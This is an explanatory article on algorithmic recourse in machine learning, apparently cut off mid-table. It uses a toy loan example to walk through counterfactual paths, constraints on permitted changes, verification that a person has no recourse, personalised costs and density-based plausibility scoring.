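# Algorithmic recourse as a path of feasible steps

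## What a recourse path is and why a single jump can mislead

Algorithmic recourse is advice on what a person can change to turn an unfavourable model decision into a favourable one. Most examples in this branch of machine learning research come from lending, but the same need arises in hiring, insurance, bail, medical treatment and other settings where organisations use models to sort people. The model is usually a classifier, a function that takes a list of facts about a person (the features) and returns one of two answers, such as "approve" or "refuse". *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defined recourse as a person's ability to get a desired outcome from a fixed model.

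American credit law requires lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal, but lenders can give a reason as brief as "length of employment" without saying how much longer the applicant would need to have been employed. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) contrasts such notices with statements like "had you earned $5,000 more, we would have approved you". Recourse research uses this second, more exact kind of statement.

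A small invented example shows most of the difficulties. A loan applicant has two features in scaled units, written as the pair (training, income). The model approves anyone whose income is at least 3, regardless of training. The applicant is at A = (1, 1), so the model refuses her.

| Point | Training | Income | Decision | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | refuse | the applicant today |
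| B | 1 | 3 | approve | high income, no further training |
| P | 2 | 1 | refuse | some training, same income |
| Q | 3 | 2 | refuse | more training, better income |
| D | 3 | 3 | approve | the same training as Q, high income |

Point A is the factual, the applicant's current feature values. Points B and D are both counterfactuals, sets of values that would receive the favourable decision. B is nearer to A, but it lies in nearly empty space because almost nobody in the lender's records combines an income of 3 with so little training. D is farther, and the applicant can reach it through P and Q.

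### The single jump

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the field its standard recipe for finding a counterfactual. Their opening example is a person whom a lender refused on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. To find such a figure, they hold the model fixed and look for the point x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

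Here x is the factual, f(x′) is the model's output at the candidate point, y′ is the desired output and d is a distance. The first term penalises a wrong output, and the second penalises distance from the person's present situation. λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. In practice one solves for x′, raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target. *P²CE* (2026), a method for generating counterfactuals, still starts from this formula.

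Wachter and colleagues suggested measuring distance by dividing the size of each feature's change by that feature's median absolute deviation (the typical gap between a person's value and the median), then adding up the results. A change in a feature that varies widely then counts for less, and the answers with the smallest total tend to alter few features.

In the toy case, suppose f returns 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the target is 1, and both features have a median absolute deviation of 1. The objective is λ at A, where the output is wrong by 1 and the distance is zero. It is 2 at B and 4 at D, where the error is zero. B is therefore better than A once λ exceeds 2, and D is worse than B for every λ. Training doesn't affect the decision, so each added unit increases the distance without reducing the error. The resulting advice is to raise income by 2 and leave training unchanged.

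The formula doesn't account for whether the answer resembles any real person, and this caused problems for Wachter and colleagues. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, one student's grade-point average went from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to −1.6. Rescaling the features fixed this, and in a second experiment, on diabetes risk, they also limited each variable to its range in the training data. Both fixes are sensible, but they work on one feature at a time, so they don't rule out B, where only the combination of values is rare. Its training level of 1 is the applicant's own, and its income of 3 is what people at D earn.

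B misleads when someone gives it to the applicant as a plan, but it can be useful for other purposes. Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people understand and contest a decision, as well as change the next one. If the lender had mistakenly recorded the applicant's income as 1 when it was really 3, B would be the right thing to tell her. They defended treating the features as independent partly as a reasonable way to look for such errors in a file. They also warned that the smallest change may not be the most helpful, and suggested working out changes in income together with changes of career.

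### From a jump to a path

A recourse path is an ordered list of states from the factual to a counterfactual, with a specified change between each pair. Small, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse*, wrote it as

x′ = x + z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ

Each step z is a list of changes to the features, and k is the number of steps. After i steps the person is at x + z₁ + … + zᵢ. The applicant's path to D has three steps: (1, 0) takes her from A to P, (1, 1) from P to Q, and (0, 1) from Q to D. They add up to (2, 2), the difference between D and A. A single jump is a path with k = 1.

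The equation constrains only the sum of the steps, so dividing any jump into smaller steps produces a path that satisfies it. The jump from A to B is (0, 2). Divided into four equal steps, it passes through (1, 1.5), (1, 2) and (1, 2.5) before reaching (1, 3). Each step looks modest, but the path still ends at B however large k is, and a finer division only places more of the states in the empty region around B. Every step also requires more income with no more training. If no employer will pay an untrained worker the last half-unit, splitting it into two quarter-units will not help.

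Even when many people are near the destination, the steps toward it may be infeasible. Splitting the straight jump from A to D in half adds a stop at (2, 2), and having people near D is not evidence that anyone is at (2, 2). Small and colleagues point out that a jump can be split in infinitely many ways. Because many methods ignore how features vary together, they cannot guarantee that any step in a given split is feasible or show what order to take the steps in. Small and colleagues give the example of a hospital patient who needs higher oxygen saturation and also needs to come off supplementary oxygen before discharge. One order may be simpler than the other, or more likely to work.

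Measured as above, the steps from A to D through P and Q cost 1, 2 and 1. The total is 4, the same as for the straight jump from A to D, because no step undoes an earlier one. All of the extra cost comes from choosing D over B.

### Why the states in between matter

Sokol, Small and Xuan (2023) observe in *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry* that leaving out the intermediate steps assumes a person can make every change at once. Real changes take months or years, and the person has to live with the partial changes in the meantime. At P the applicant has paid for a course, her income has not moved and the lender would still refuse her. If she cannot afford to stay there until she finds better work, the path fails at P, however good D is.

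The state she reaches may also differ from the one in the advice. Barocas and colleagues described a lender whose model uses income and length of employment. An applicant who is told to "increase your income" may take a better-paid job, which resets his length of employment to zero, and the lender may refuse him again. If he waits for a raise instead, both features go up, and a smaller raise than the advice called for can be enough. Someone could notice this difference in a list of states, but not in a list of target values.

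People also stop part way through the recommended changes. *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhou, 2023) gives some ordinary reasons. A person told to pay down four credit cards may have the savings for only two, or a person told to seek a monthly raise of $1,000 may gamble that $800 will be enough. If they apply again and are rejected, most methods compute the new advice from their current state alone, so it can point in a different direction and waste the earlier effort. Zhou constructed cases in which a person moves back and forth between two states forever.

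Even if the advice doesn't change, each state determines which steps are possible next. The raise that takes the applicant from Q to D may be available only to people with Q's training. Some steps also rule out later ones. In an example from Sokol and colleagues, taking a full-time job means the applicant can no longer qualify for a loan by way of higher education.

There is some evidence that people judge advice this way. In the user study reported in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), one participant ruled out any income rise above 20% because it would mean changing jobs. Another refused any target credit score above 780 because getting past it would take years of on-time payments. Both were judging end points, but they objected to the steps needed to reach them. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) cites a related finding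 that the perceived actionability of a recommendation affected people's acceptance of the decision only when that actionability was low. People seem to care a good deal about whether they can carry out the advice at all, and much less about further improvements in actionability.

### Valid, plausible, actionable, feasible

A path can fail on validity, plausibility, actionability or feasibility, and it can fail on any one of these while meeting the other three. Validity depends only on whether the end of the path receives the favourable decision. A state is plausible if it resembles cases in the data, which researchers usually judge by density (how concentrated the data are around it) or by the distance to its neighbours. A change is actionable if the person can make it herself and it breaks no stated constraint. A state or step is feasible if it could occur in reality for this person. The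 features alone cannot establish this, so any claim of feasibility needs a test.

A path fails *validity* if the model still refuses the applicant at the end of it. Here the applicant trains, finds better work, reaches Q and applies. Each step was within her power and she took it, and the records contain people like her, but the model refuses her because her income is 2.

An uncle offers the untrained applicant a job at an income of 3. She can accept it, and the signed contract shows that it can happen. The model approves her at B, but B is implausible because almost no recorded person lies there. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) warns that the model may classify such an unusual person with little confidence.

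Suppose the applicant is at Q, and her employer has announced that it will regrade every post like hers to an income of 3. D is valid and plausible, and the announcement is good evidence that the change can occur, but D is not *actionable* because nothing she does brings the change about. Credit scores are similar because they change as a result of other things, and nobody can set their own directly.

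*Feasibility.* The advice to go from A to D in one step is not feasible, because the loan offer closes in a month and two units of training take a year. This is true even though D is plausible and valid, and she can enrol on a course and look for better pay. The step also meets the only stated constraint, which is that training cannot fall.

The literature does not always separate these terms so clearly. Karimi and colleagues distinguish plausibility from actionability with the example of a doctoral student denied a US visa: a similar student born elsewhere is entirely plausible, but nobody can change their birthplace. But they use "feasibility" as another name for actionability. In *P²CE*, a feasible state is one that this individual could reach. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, instead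 require a traversable path through existing data points, and note that definitions of such properties vary widely. The uncle's job offer is feasible under the *P²CE* definition but would probably not meet the requirement for a path through existing data points, so two papers could report opposite results for the same advice.

### Early history

The first change to the 2017 formula was to require actionability. Ustun and colleagues objected that the formula could produce recommendations people cannot follow, and replaced it with a constrained problem: minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x). The action a is a list of changes, +1 stands for approval, and A(x) is the set of actions open to a person with features x. A solver then returns the lowest-cost permitted action, such as going from five credit cards to three, or proves that none exists and the model offers this person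 no recourse. That proof was an advance, but the action is still a single jump. The applicant can change their income, so B remains the lowest-cost answer unless someone adds a constraint that ties income to training.

Paths first entered the subject as a way to test whether training data support a counterfactual. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) showed that classifiers can make questionable decisions in regions without training data, and that methods for finding counterfactuals can return points there. They proposed accepting a counterfactual only if a continuous path joins it to a correctly classified training case without crossing the decision boundary. This path runs from the counterfactual to the data, so it doesn't depend on where the person starts. B passes the test with just one correctly approved person at D, because every point on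 the line from B to D has an income of 3 and gets approval.

The argument for a well-supported path from the person to the counterfactual came from Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, a paper they presented at a conference in February 2020. One of their examples is close to the toy case: advice to double one's salary may be of little use to a low-skilled mortgage applicant who has not first gained skills. They illustrated the argument with a figure of four counterfactuals for one person, labelled A to D (different points from those of the toy, where A is the applicant). Their A is the nearest and their B is safely inside the approved region, but both lie where data are sparse. Their C lies among plenty of data, with no dense route leading to it. They preferred D, which is farther than C but has a dense path all the way from the person. They asked for a feasible end point and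 a continuous, feasible path to it, one that is dense along its length and fairly short, and they supplied an algorithm, also called FACE, to search for one. (Their version of the 2017 formula has λ on the distance instead of the error, so raising it would pull the answer back towards the person.)

Density is an imperfect stand-in for feasibility. The presence of many recorded people between the applicant and D shows that such states exist, but not that anyone moved from one to the next, since each record may belong to a different person who never changed. Poyiadzi and colleagues left the comparison with real changes over time to future work. Small and colleagues later objected that requiring small steps between recorded cases can leave people in sparse regions with no path. Those people may belong to groups that are underrepresented in the data. The broader idea has lasted, and *Explanations-Driven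 Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) uses the term "sequential recourse" for advice that people carry out gradually, with new advice if they fall short.

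## Deciding which changes are allowed at each step

Before searching for a path, the builder has to specify which changes the search may use. These rules contain most of the method's information about people's lives. If they are too loose, the search can return advice that nobody can follow, such as becoming younger or holding half a credit card, and if they are too tight, it can find no options for a person who has some.

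### Writing the rules down

In this table, x is the current value of a feature and a is the change to it, so the new value is x + a.

| Type of rule | Example | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The number of dependents stays the same | a = 0 |
| One-way | People can gain a degree but not lose one | a ≥ 0 |
| Bounds and discrete levels | People hold a whole number of credit cards, up to 10 | x + a ∈ {0, 1, …, 10} |
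| Category | A person is an owner, a renter or neither | the three new values are each 0 or 1 and add up to 1 |
| Logical link | Only people with a savings account have a balance in one | new balance ≤ M × (1 if she has an account, 0 if not), with M above any real balance |
| Linked change | A degree takes three years, so age rises too | a(age) ≥ 3 × a(degree) |
| Personal refusal | This applicant will not move house | a(address) = 0, for her only |

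In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) suggest collecting such rules from experts in ordinary language and then turning them into equations. It is easy to make mistakes in the translation. For example, in *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) print a rule that should allow working hours only for people with jobs, but two of its features are swapped. As printed, the rule lets an unemployed person work 40 hours a week and doesn't let an employed person work zero hours.

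Rules can also conflict. Nobody can choose their age, so a builder may mark age as fixed. Together with the rule that a degree adds three years, this makes the degree impossible. The solution is to treat age as something the person cannot change directly but that rises as a result of other changes. (Less certain effects than the passing of time call for a causal model.)

Rules about a single feature are usually easier to enforce than rules that link several. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan, 2026) draws recommendations from a probability distribution over favourable cases. It enforces the rules for fixed and one-way features exactly, by restricting the values each feature can take. It enforces causal links between features by drawing candidates and discarding those that break a rule.

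### The cheapest permitted action

Together the rules define A(x), the set from which Ustun and colleagues pick the cheapest action that gets approval. They do this for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results with a constant and approve anyone whose total is at least zero. For each feature j that the person can change, the builder lists the permitted changes aⱼ₁, aⱼ₂ and so on, and gives each a cost cⱼₖ. A switch vⱼₖ is 1 if the plan uses that change and 0 if it doesn't. The result is an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers:

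minimise Σⱼ Σₖ cⱼₖ vⱼₖ

subject to Σⱼ wⱼ aⱼ ≥ −s, where aⱼ = Σₖ aⱼₖ vⱼₖ and Σₖ vⱼₖ ≤ 1 for each j

Here w stands for the weights and s for the person's current total. The first constraint requires the changes to bring the total up to zero, and the last allows at most one listed change per feature.

The toy model's total is income minus 3. At A this is −2, so the changes must add 2. Training and income can each rise by 0, 1 or 2, at a cost of 1 per unit. The solver returns a rise of 2 in income, which leads to B. Suppose we add a rule that income can rise only if training reaches 2. We express this by requiring that the sum of the two income switches not exceed the sum of the two training switches. The lowest-cost action is now to raise training by 1 and income by 2, which leads to (2, 3) and has a cost of 3.

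In the experiments of Ustun and colleagues, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to return either the best action or a proof that none exists. The proof covers only the changes on the list of allowed changes, so if the list doesn't include a large enough raise, the solver would wrongly report that no action exists.

The bounds therefore need to be chosen carefully. Ustun and colleagues show that if no feature has a bound, a linear model offers recourse to everyone as long as it uses at least one feature that people can change. That recourse might be to raise one's income from $50,000 to $1 million. If every feature has bounds and at least one is fixed, the model may leave some people without recourse. Ustun and colleagues recommend loose bounds, since the cost function will give absurd advice a very high value. In *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data*, Dong,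 Zhang and colleagues (2026) state the same two results for models that learn from examples supplied with each query, and warn against bounds that are too loose as well as too tight. Loose bounds make sense in an audit, where the worst error is a false claim that someone has no recourse, but advice for an applicant needs tighter bounds.

### Rules for the end point and rules for each step

The integer program treats the whole change as one action, so its rules compare only the end with the start. On a path, the builder can apply the rules again at every state:

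xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁ ∈ A(xᵢ₋₁) for every step i

Suppose the applicant's income can rise by at most 1 per step, and only once her training is at least 2. The jump from A to B breaks both parts of this rule, because her income rises by 2 while her training is 1. Splitting the jump into four equal steps satisfies the first part but not the second. The path through P and Q to D satisfies both. Her income doesn't change on the way to P, then rises by 1 in each of the steps to Q and D, which she begins with training levels of 2 and 3. A direct jump from A to D breaks the rule, even though she is allowed to reach D through P and Q.

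"Once her training is at least 2" refers to the start of the step. If it referred to the end, she could finish the course and get the raise in the same step, going straight from A to (2, 2). The rule also lets her go from P to (2, 2) and then to (2, 3), for a total cost of 3, which is less than the path to D. The rule doesn't depend on whether any real people are at (2, 3), so choosing between that point and D requires data. When the search runs over a graph of recorded cases, the builder can enforce a step rule by removing the connections that break it.

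It is a mistake to put a step rule into a program that allows only one action. At A, the rule above permits no rise in income. The solver would therefore find no action that works and report a proof that the applicant has no recourse, even though she can get approval in three steps.

Small changes that the rules allow at each step can add up to too large a change over a long path. Suppose the software lets training fall by up to 0.1 per step to allow for rounding errors. The applicant's training could then fall from 1 to 0 in ten steps without breaking the rule. The builder should therefore also check every state against the start. For a one-way feature, it is better to compare each state with the highest value so far, because a check against the start would still let the applicant gain two units of training and then slowly lose them.

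Changes within a personal limit can add up in the same way. Four raises of 20% would each stay within the limit of the user-study participant who refused any income rise above 20%, but together they would more than double the participant's income (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). The participant wanted to avoid changing jobs, which suggests the limit applies to each raise rather than the total, but the builder would have to ask.

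### Proving that someone has no recourse

A reachable set contains every state that a person can get to through permitted actions. Kothari and colleagues write it as R(x) = {x + a : a ∈ A(x)} and use it for what they call recourse verification. They list states in the set and run the model on each. If the model approves any of them, the person has recourse. If it refuses all of them, this proves that the person has no recourse only if the list is complete; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

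Their set covers a single action from x, so for a path the builder has to repeat the calculation from each new state. Suppose the toy applicant's training and income can each be only 1, 2 or 3, and can never fall. Under the step rule above, which doesn't limit how fast training can rise, she can be at (1, 1), (2, 1) or (3, 1) after one step. A second step adds (2, 2) and (3, 2), a third adds (2, 3) and (3, 3), and a fourth adds nothing. She can reach seven of the nine states, including two that would get approval, but she can't reach B in any number of steps.

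For real data, Kothari and colleagues have a solver find the smallest permitted action, record where it leads, forbid that action and solve again until no actions remain. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of features, so they divide the features into groups with no rules linking them, list the possible values of each group separately and then combine the lists. The resulting list doesn't depend on the model, so a lender can reuse it to compare several models.

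A model's error rate is sometimes enough to show that an applicant has recourse. Suppose the data include 100 people who repaid their loans, 10 of them at states the applicant can reach, and the model wrongly refuses 8 of the 100. Even if all 8 are among those 10, the model approves the other 2, so the applicant has recourse.

An accurate model can leave people with no way to change its decision. In an example from Kothari and colleagues, a model uses only two facts: whether the person has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both can change from no to yes but never back, so someone with two yeses can't change either answer. The most accurate model refuses all 42 people in this group because 27 of them failed to repay, which leaves the 15 who did repay without recourse too.

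Kothari and colleagues then tested three types of model on three credit datasets, using rules that they considered indisputable. They measured the share of refused applicants who had no recourse:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| heloc | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| german | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| givemecredit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

XGBoost and random forests both combine many decision trees. On heloc, XGBoost ranked applicants by risk about as well as the random forest, so a lender could have chosen it to leave fewer people without recourse. On givemecredit, the random forest left far fewer people without recourse, so a lender has to compare the models on each dataset.

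Enforcing only simple rules can make recourse look far more common than it is. On the heloc dataset with logistic regression, the method of Ustun and colleagues returned an action for 99.9% of refused applicants when it required only that fixed features stay unchanged and that values be valid. Kothari and colleagues found that 95.5% of refused applicants received an action that broke at least one of the full set of rules.

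A proof that someone has no recourse depends on the rules about which changes are allowed. For the german dataset, Kothari and colleagues treated the size and length of the loan as fixed. Using the same dataset, Ustun and colleagues had generated advice to ask for a smaller loan, in one case $3,684 instead of $7,432. If applicants can do that, some of the people in the table may have recourse. Kothari and colleagues argue that an audit should use only rules that hold for everyone. Personal limits can only shrink a reachable set, so anyone without recourse under the general rules also has none under her own. The argument is sound if the general rules are true, but the rule that applicants can't change the loan size is doubtful.

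### When a search finds nothing

A failed search for an action is much weaker evidence that none exists than a proof is. DiCE, a method that generates several different counterfactuals, found no action for 42.7% of the heloc applicants whom XGBoost refused, but about half of these people did have recourse. Kothari and colleagues say such failures are common because some methods search only recorded cases, while others generate candidates first and then discard those that break the rules, so they can miss a permitted action that was never among the candidates. Ustun and colleagues add that replacing a complex model with a linear approximation near the person may find an action but cannot prove that none exists.

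Testing one feature at a time can also mislead. If income can rise only along with training, changing either one alone won't get the toy applicant approved, but changing both will. When no single-feature change works, *Feature Responsiveness Scores* recommends that the lender tell developers or regulators if the person has no recourse. If she needs to change several features together, it recommends that the explanation include a warning not to treat them as independent.

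Nobody can list every reachable state when features are continuous. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, draw reachable states at random instead. If at least a share τ of the draws would get approval on average, the chance that n draws all meet refusal is at most (1 − τ)ⁿ. To push that chance below α, they need

n > log α / log(1 − τ)

For τ = 1% and α = 5%, the test requires 299 draws. If every draw is refused, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of random permitted changes would work. A person could still fail the test if only a small set of permitted changes would work for them.

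Using this test, Cheon and colleagues trained a model to predict which of 29,400 released defendants in New York State would be arrested again within three years. They let prior arrests fall to zero and participation in programmes rise, but held age and other personal characteristics fixed. Of the people predicted to be arrested again, 17.3% had predictions that no allowed change could alter. The researchers then relaxed one rule at a time to find the cause, and relaxing the rules on age at release and a record of drug abuse had the largest effects. Ustun and colleagues had traced a lack of recourse in a credit model to a variable for whether a person had *ever* defaulted on a loan. They suggested using whether the person had defaulted *recently* instead, because that can change.

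Checking only the people on file can miss later applicants who have no recourse. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) looks for whole ranges of feature values in which nobody has recourse. Its method works for linear models and proves that recourse is impossible by combining inequalities into a contradiction. In the toy case, suppose a rule limits the applicant's income to 2. Approval requires an income of at least 3, or −income ≤ −3. Adding this to income ≤ 2 gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so no permitted action can lead to approval. Farkas' lemma, a standard result in linear optimisation, guarantees that such a combination exists whenever a set of linear inequalities in continuous variables has no solution. For discrete features, the method looks for a separate proof for each combination of values that cannot be treated as continuous.

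The check needs only the model and a description of the population, so an outsider can run it without personal data. According to Cheon and colleagues, Lawless and colleagues showed that a risk score from Pennsylvania's sentencing commission predicts that every male defendant under 21 will reoffend, whatever his criminal history. Outside experts had audited the score periodically without noticing this.

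### Features are not actions

So far, a change in a feature has stood for something a person can do. Barocas and colleagues object that the two often don't match, as in their example of the raise and the new job. Timing adds another difficulty. Suppose an applicant would qualify with either $5,000 more income or six more months in the same job. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, there is no reason to recommend it, since she would qualify by staying in her job that long. If she needs the loan now and can move to a better-paid job tomorrow, income may be the better feature to mention. Advice also tends to leave out what has to stay the same. Someone told only to earn more and owe less may change jobs without knowing that length of employment affects the model's decision.

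A builder can partly answer this objection by defining steps as things people do. "Change jobs" could raise income by 1 and reset length of employment to zero, while "wait a year" could add a year to both age and length of employment. A(x) would then contain these packages instead of separate changes to each feature. Someone still has to know what each package does, and Barocas and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify all of these connections in advance. Ustun and colleagues suggest a more modest remedy, adding a list of features that must not change, which requires knowledge only of the model.

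### What a change costs a particular person

Ustun and colleagues define the cost of changing a feature as the shift in a person's percentile within the population, so a rise in income from the 50th to the 70th percentile counts as 0.20. When an action changes several features, they count only the largest shift in their audits. This puts all features on one scale, but Barocas and colleagues argue that scales taken from data are arbitrary. A year of employment might equal $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, and neither figure reflects the effort a given applicant would have to make.

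The same change can be much harder for one person than for another with the same recorded data. De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, give the example of a lender that advises someone to cut monthly expenses when those expenses are medical bills for a recent illness. The lender could learn about such circumstances by collecting data on applicants' health, families and plans. Barocas and colleagues point out the paradox that advice meant to support people's autonomy would then depend on invading their privacy.

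De Toni and colleagues ask people to choose between plans instead. Their system, PEAR, assumes that changing feature k costs

wₖ × |change in k| + Σⱼ wⱼₖ sⱼ

where the s terms are the current values of features that make k easier or harder to change, and the weights w differ from person to person. Suppose that for the toy applicant a unit of training costs 1, and raising income by 1 costs 3 − 0.5 × training. To get from A to (2, 2), she pays 1 + 2 = 3 if she trains first and 2.5 + 1 = 3.5 if she raises her income first. The formula can therefore take the order of the steps into account.

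PEAR starts with a probability distribution over the weights for the whole population. It shows the person a few complete plans, selected so that her choice is likely to be informative, and she picks the one she prefers. PEAR uses her choice to update the distribution, then moves to the state after the first action of the chosen plan and repeats the process from there, so her choices also provide information about her preferences in intermediate states. After her last choice, it searches for a plan that requires little effort according to the average of the updated weights.

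The tests used simulated people from two datasets, Adult (census records with income levels) and GiveMeSomeCredit, with 300 people in each test set. De Toni and colleagues measured how much more effort a plan took than the person's ideal plan, on a scale where 0 is the ideal and 1 is the result of using average weights. After ten questions, this excess on Adult was about 0.09 when people saw four plans at a time and always chose the easiest, and about 0.40 when they saw two and sometimes chose badly. On GiveMeSomeCredit, the figures were 0.15 and 0.45.

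With imperfect answers, PEAR's plans cost an average of 147 on Adult and 100 on the credit data. FARE, the search method PEAR builds on, looks for short plans and ignores personal costs, and its plans cost 286 and 162. Plans from another method, CSCF, cost only slightly more than PEAR's, at 154 and 101, but CSCF found valid plans for only 78% and 57% of people, compared with nearly 100% and 89% for PEAR. FACE did worse than PEAR on both cost and the share of people helped. PEAR found no valid plan for 42% of the credit applicants whom the model scored lowest.

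These are good results for so few questions, but the simulation favored PEAR. The simulated people's costs followed PEAR's own formula, and the researchers drew their weights from the same kind of distribution that PEAR starts with. Real applicants may not have such orderly preferences, and De Toni and colleagues acknowledged that recourse research still lacked tests with real users. Each of PEAR's actions also changes a single feature, so the objection that features are not actions still applies.

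A high cost also doesn't rule out a change. Suppose an applicant cannot move house because she looks after a parent, and moving is the only way to get approval. PEAR could still recommend moving, however high a cost it learned for that change, because no lower-cost plan would exist. A limit like this belongs in A(x), even if the result is a proof that she has no recourse.

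## Measuring how well data support a point and a route

The step rule in the previous section lets the applicant get approval at either (2, 3) or D. To choose between them, a builder can use the lender's records to score each state and then combine the scores along each route.

### Scoring a single state

Four kinds of score are common:

| Score | Value for a state x | What the builder chooses |
|---|---|---|
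| Kernel density estimate | Put a small bump on every record and average the heights of the bumps at x | The shape and width of the bump |
| Distance to the k nearest neighbours | The distance from x to its k-th closest record | k and the distance |
| Local outlier factor | How crowded x's neighbours are, divided by how crowded x is | k and the distance |
| Likelihood under a fitted model | Fit a probability distribution to the records and evaluate it at x | The type of model and its settings |

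Good support means a high value for the first and last scores but a low value for the other two.

With a *kernel density estimate*, the width of the bump around each record matters most. A record at D is 2 units from B. If the bumps are bell curves with a width of 0.5, this record adds 0.03% as much density at B as it does at D. With a width of 1 it adds 14%, and with a width of 2 it adds 61%, so B looks well supported even though almost nobody is there. Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza (2025), in *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning*, tried widths from 0.1 to 1 and kept the one that best predicted records left out of the estimate. This is a sensible default, but the best width for the data as a whole may still blur a gap that matters to one applicant.

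The *distance to the nearest neighbours* needs no bumps, but it depends heavily on how the builder scales the features. *FAT Forensics* (2019), which presents a Python toolbox for auditing models, scored 10,000 records this way and examined one that seemed isolated. Its value for the feature "fnlwgt" was 1,226,583, higher than 99.99% of the data. In census data this feature is a survey weight, the number of people a record stands for, so it has no bearing on whether such a person could exist. The choice of k also matters, because with k = 1 a single mistaken record makes everything near it look well supported.

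The *local outlier factor* compares a state x with its own surroundings instead of the whole dataset. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) uses it to train a generator of counterfactuals and to judge the results. To calculate it, take the distance from x to each of its k nearest neighbours. If a distance is shorter than that neighbour's distance to its own k-th neighbour, the longer distance replaces it. The local density of x is 1 divided by the average of these distances, and the factor is the average local density of the neighbours divided by that of x. If the neighbours are about 0.2 from one another and x is 0.8 from all of them, the neighbours' local density is about 5, that of x is 1.25, and the factor is about 4.

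A factor near 1 means only that x is about as crowded as its neighbours, which is also true in the middle of an evenly sparse region. Markou and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a sign of a dense region. They also take the neighbours from the generated counterfactuals, so a batch that all landed in the same empty region could score well. An auditor should take the neighbours from real records.

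A *fitted model* can handle more complicated data, but its scores mean little on their own. Valero-Leal and colleagues fitted two models to environmental data on 3,142 US counties. The average log-likelihood was −137.89 under a Bayesian network (a model of which features depend directly on which others) and −98.93 under a normalizing flow (a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution to match the data), so a threshold that suits one would be useless for the other. In their tests on synthetic data, Valero-Leal and colleagues therefore set each dataset's threshold relative to the mean and standard deviation of its scores.

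A plausibility measure also depends on which records its model is fitted to. Sabu and colleagues use a model fitted only to people with favourable outcomes. This is reasonable for an end point but less suitable for a path, because many people at the intermediate states may have had unfavourable outcomes.

### Many features, categories and small groups

All four scores become less reliable as the number of features grows. Suppose records are spread evenly and a state's neighbours are the records within a band covering a tenth of each feature's range. With two features, the neighbourhood contains 1% of the records. With ten, it contains one in ten billion, so almost every state appears to have no neighbours unless the builder widens the bands until they cover very different people. Markou and colleagues address this by computing the local outlier factor in a latent space, the compressed coordinates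 in which a generative model represents the data. This makes estimation easier, but the score then depends on how well the compression keeps different people apart.

Density is also hard to measure for categorical features. If 0 means no degree and 1 means a degree, the midpoint is half a degree, and the density there has no useful meaning. Poyiadzi and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only continuous distributions, although they say the method can still work with discrete features. Categories also produce many identical records, and when more than k records are identical, the distance to the k-th neighbour is zero and the estimated density is infinite. Valero-Leal and colleagues removed features with fewer than 20 distinct values, along with those whose values were nearly all in a few narrow ranges. This removed 13 of the 139 features in the county data. A lender who did the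 same would lose home ownership and most facts about education. It is better to fit a model that gives each category a probability, and to score a change of category by the states before and after it.

Small groups can look implausible just because they are small. Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, warn that if a model uses ethnicity, density may be higher for the ethnic majority, which leads to worse explanations for minorities. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the records and has the same pattern of training and income as everyone else. Its density at every state is about a fiftieth of the majority's, so a single threshold could exclude the whole group. Estimating density separately within each group removes this difference, but the estimate uses fewer records. The local outlier factor can also help if k is smaller than the group, because otherwise the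 neighbours include members of the majority.

### From states to a route

A path can go wrong between two well-supported states, so the builder also needs a score for the stretch that joins them. The usual measure is density-weighted length, the length of a route with each stretch made more expensive where data are sparse:

cost of route γ = ∫ f(p(γ(t))) · |γ′(t)| dt

Here γ(t) is the position at time t, |γ′(t)| dt is the length of a very short piece of the route, p is the density there and f is a function that falls as density rises. Poyiadzi and colleagues approximate this integral by splitting the route into straight segments and checking the density once in the middle of each:

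cost of segment from x to z ≈ f(p((x + z)/2)) · ‖x − z‖

In their experiments, f was the negative logarithm. The table applies −ln(p) to the toy case, with densities scaled so that the highest density anywhere is 1. Lengths here are straight-line distances, so the step from P to Q has length 1.414 instead of the 2 we get by adding up the changes.

| Segment | Length | Midpoint density | −ln(p) | Cost |
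|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | 0.01 | 4.605 | 9.21 |
| A to P | 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.69 |
| P to Q | 1.414 | 0.4 | 0.916 | 1.30 |
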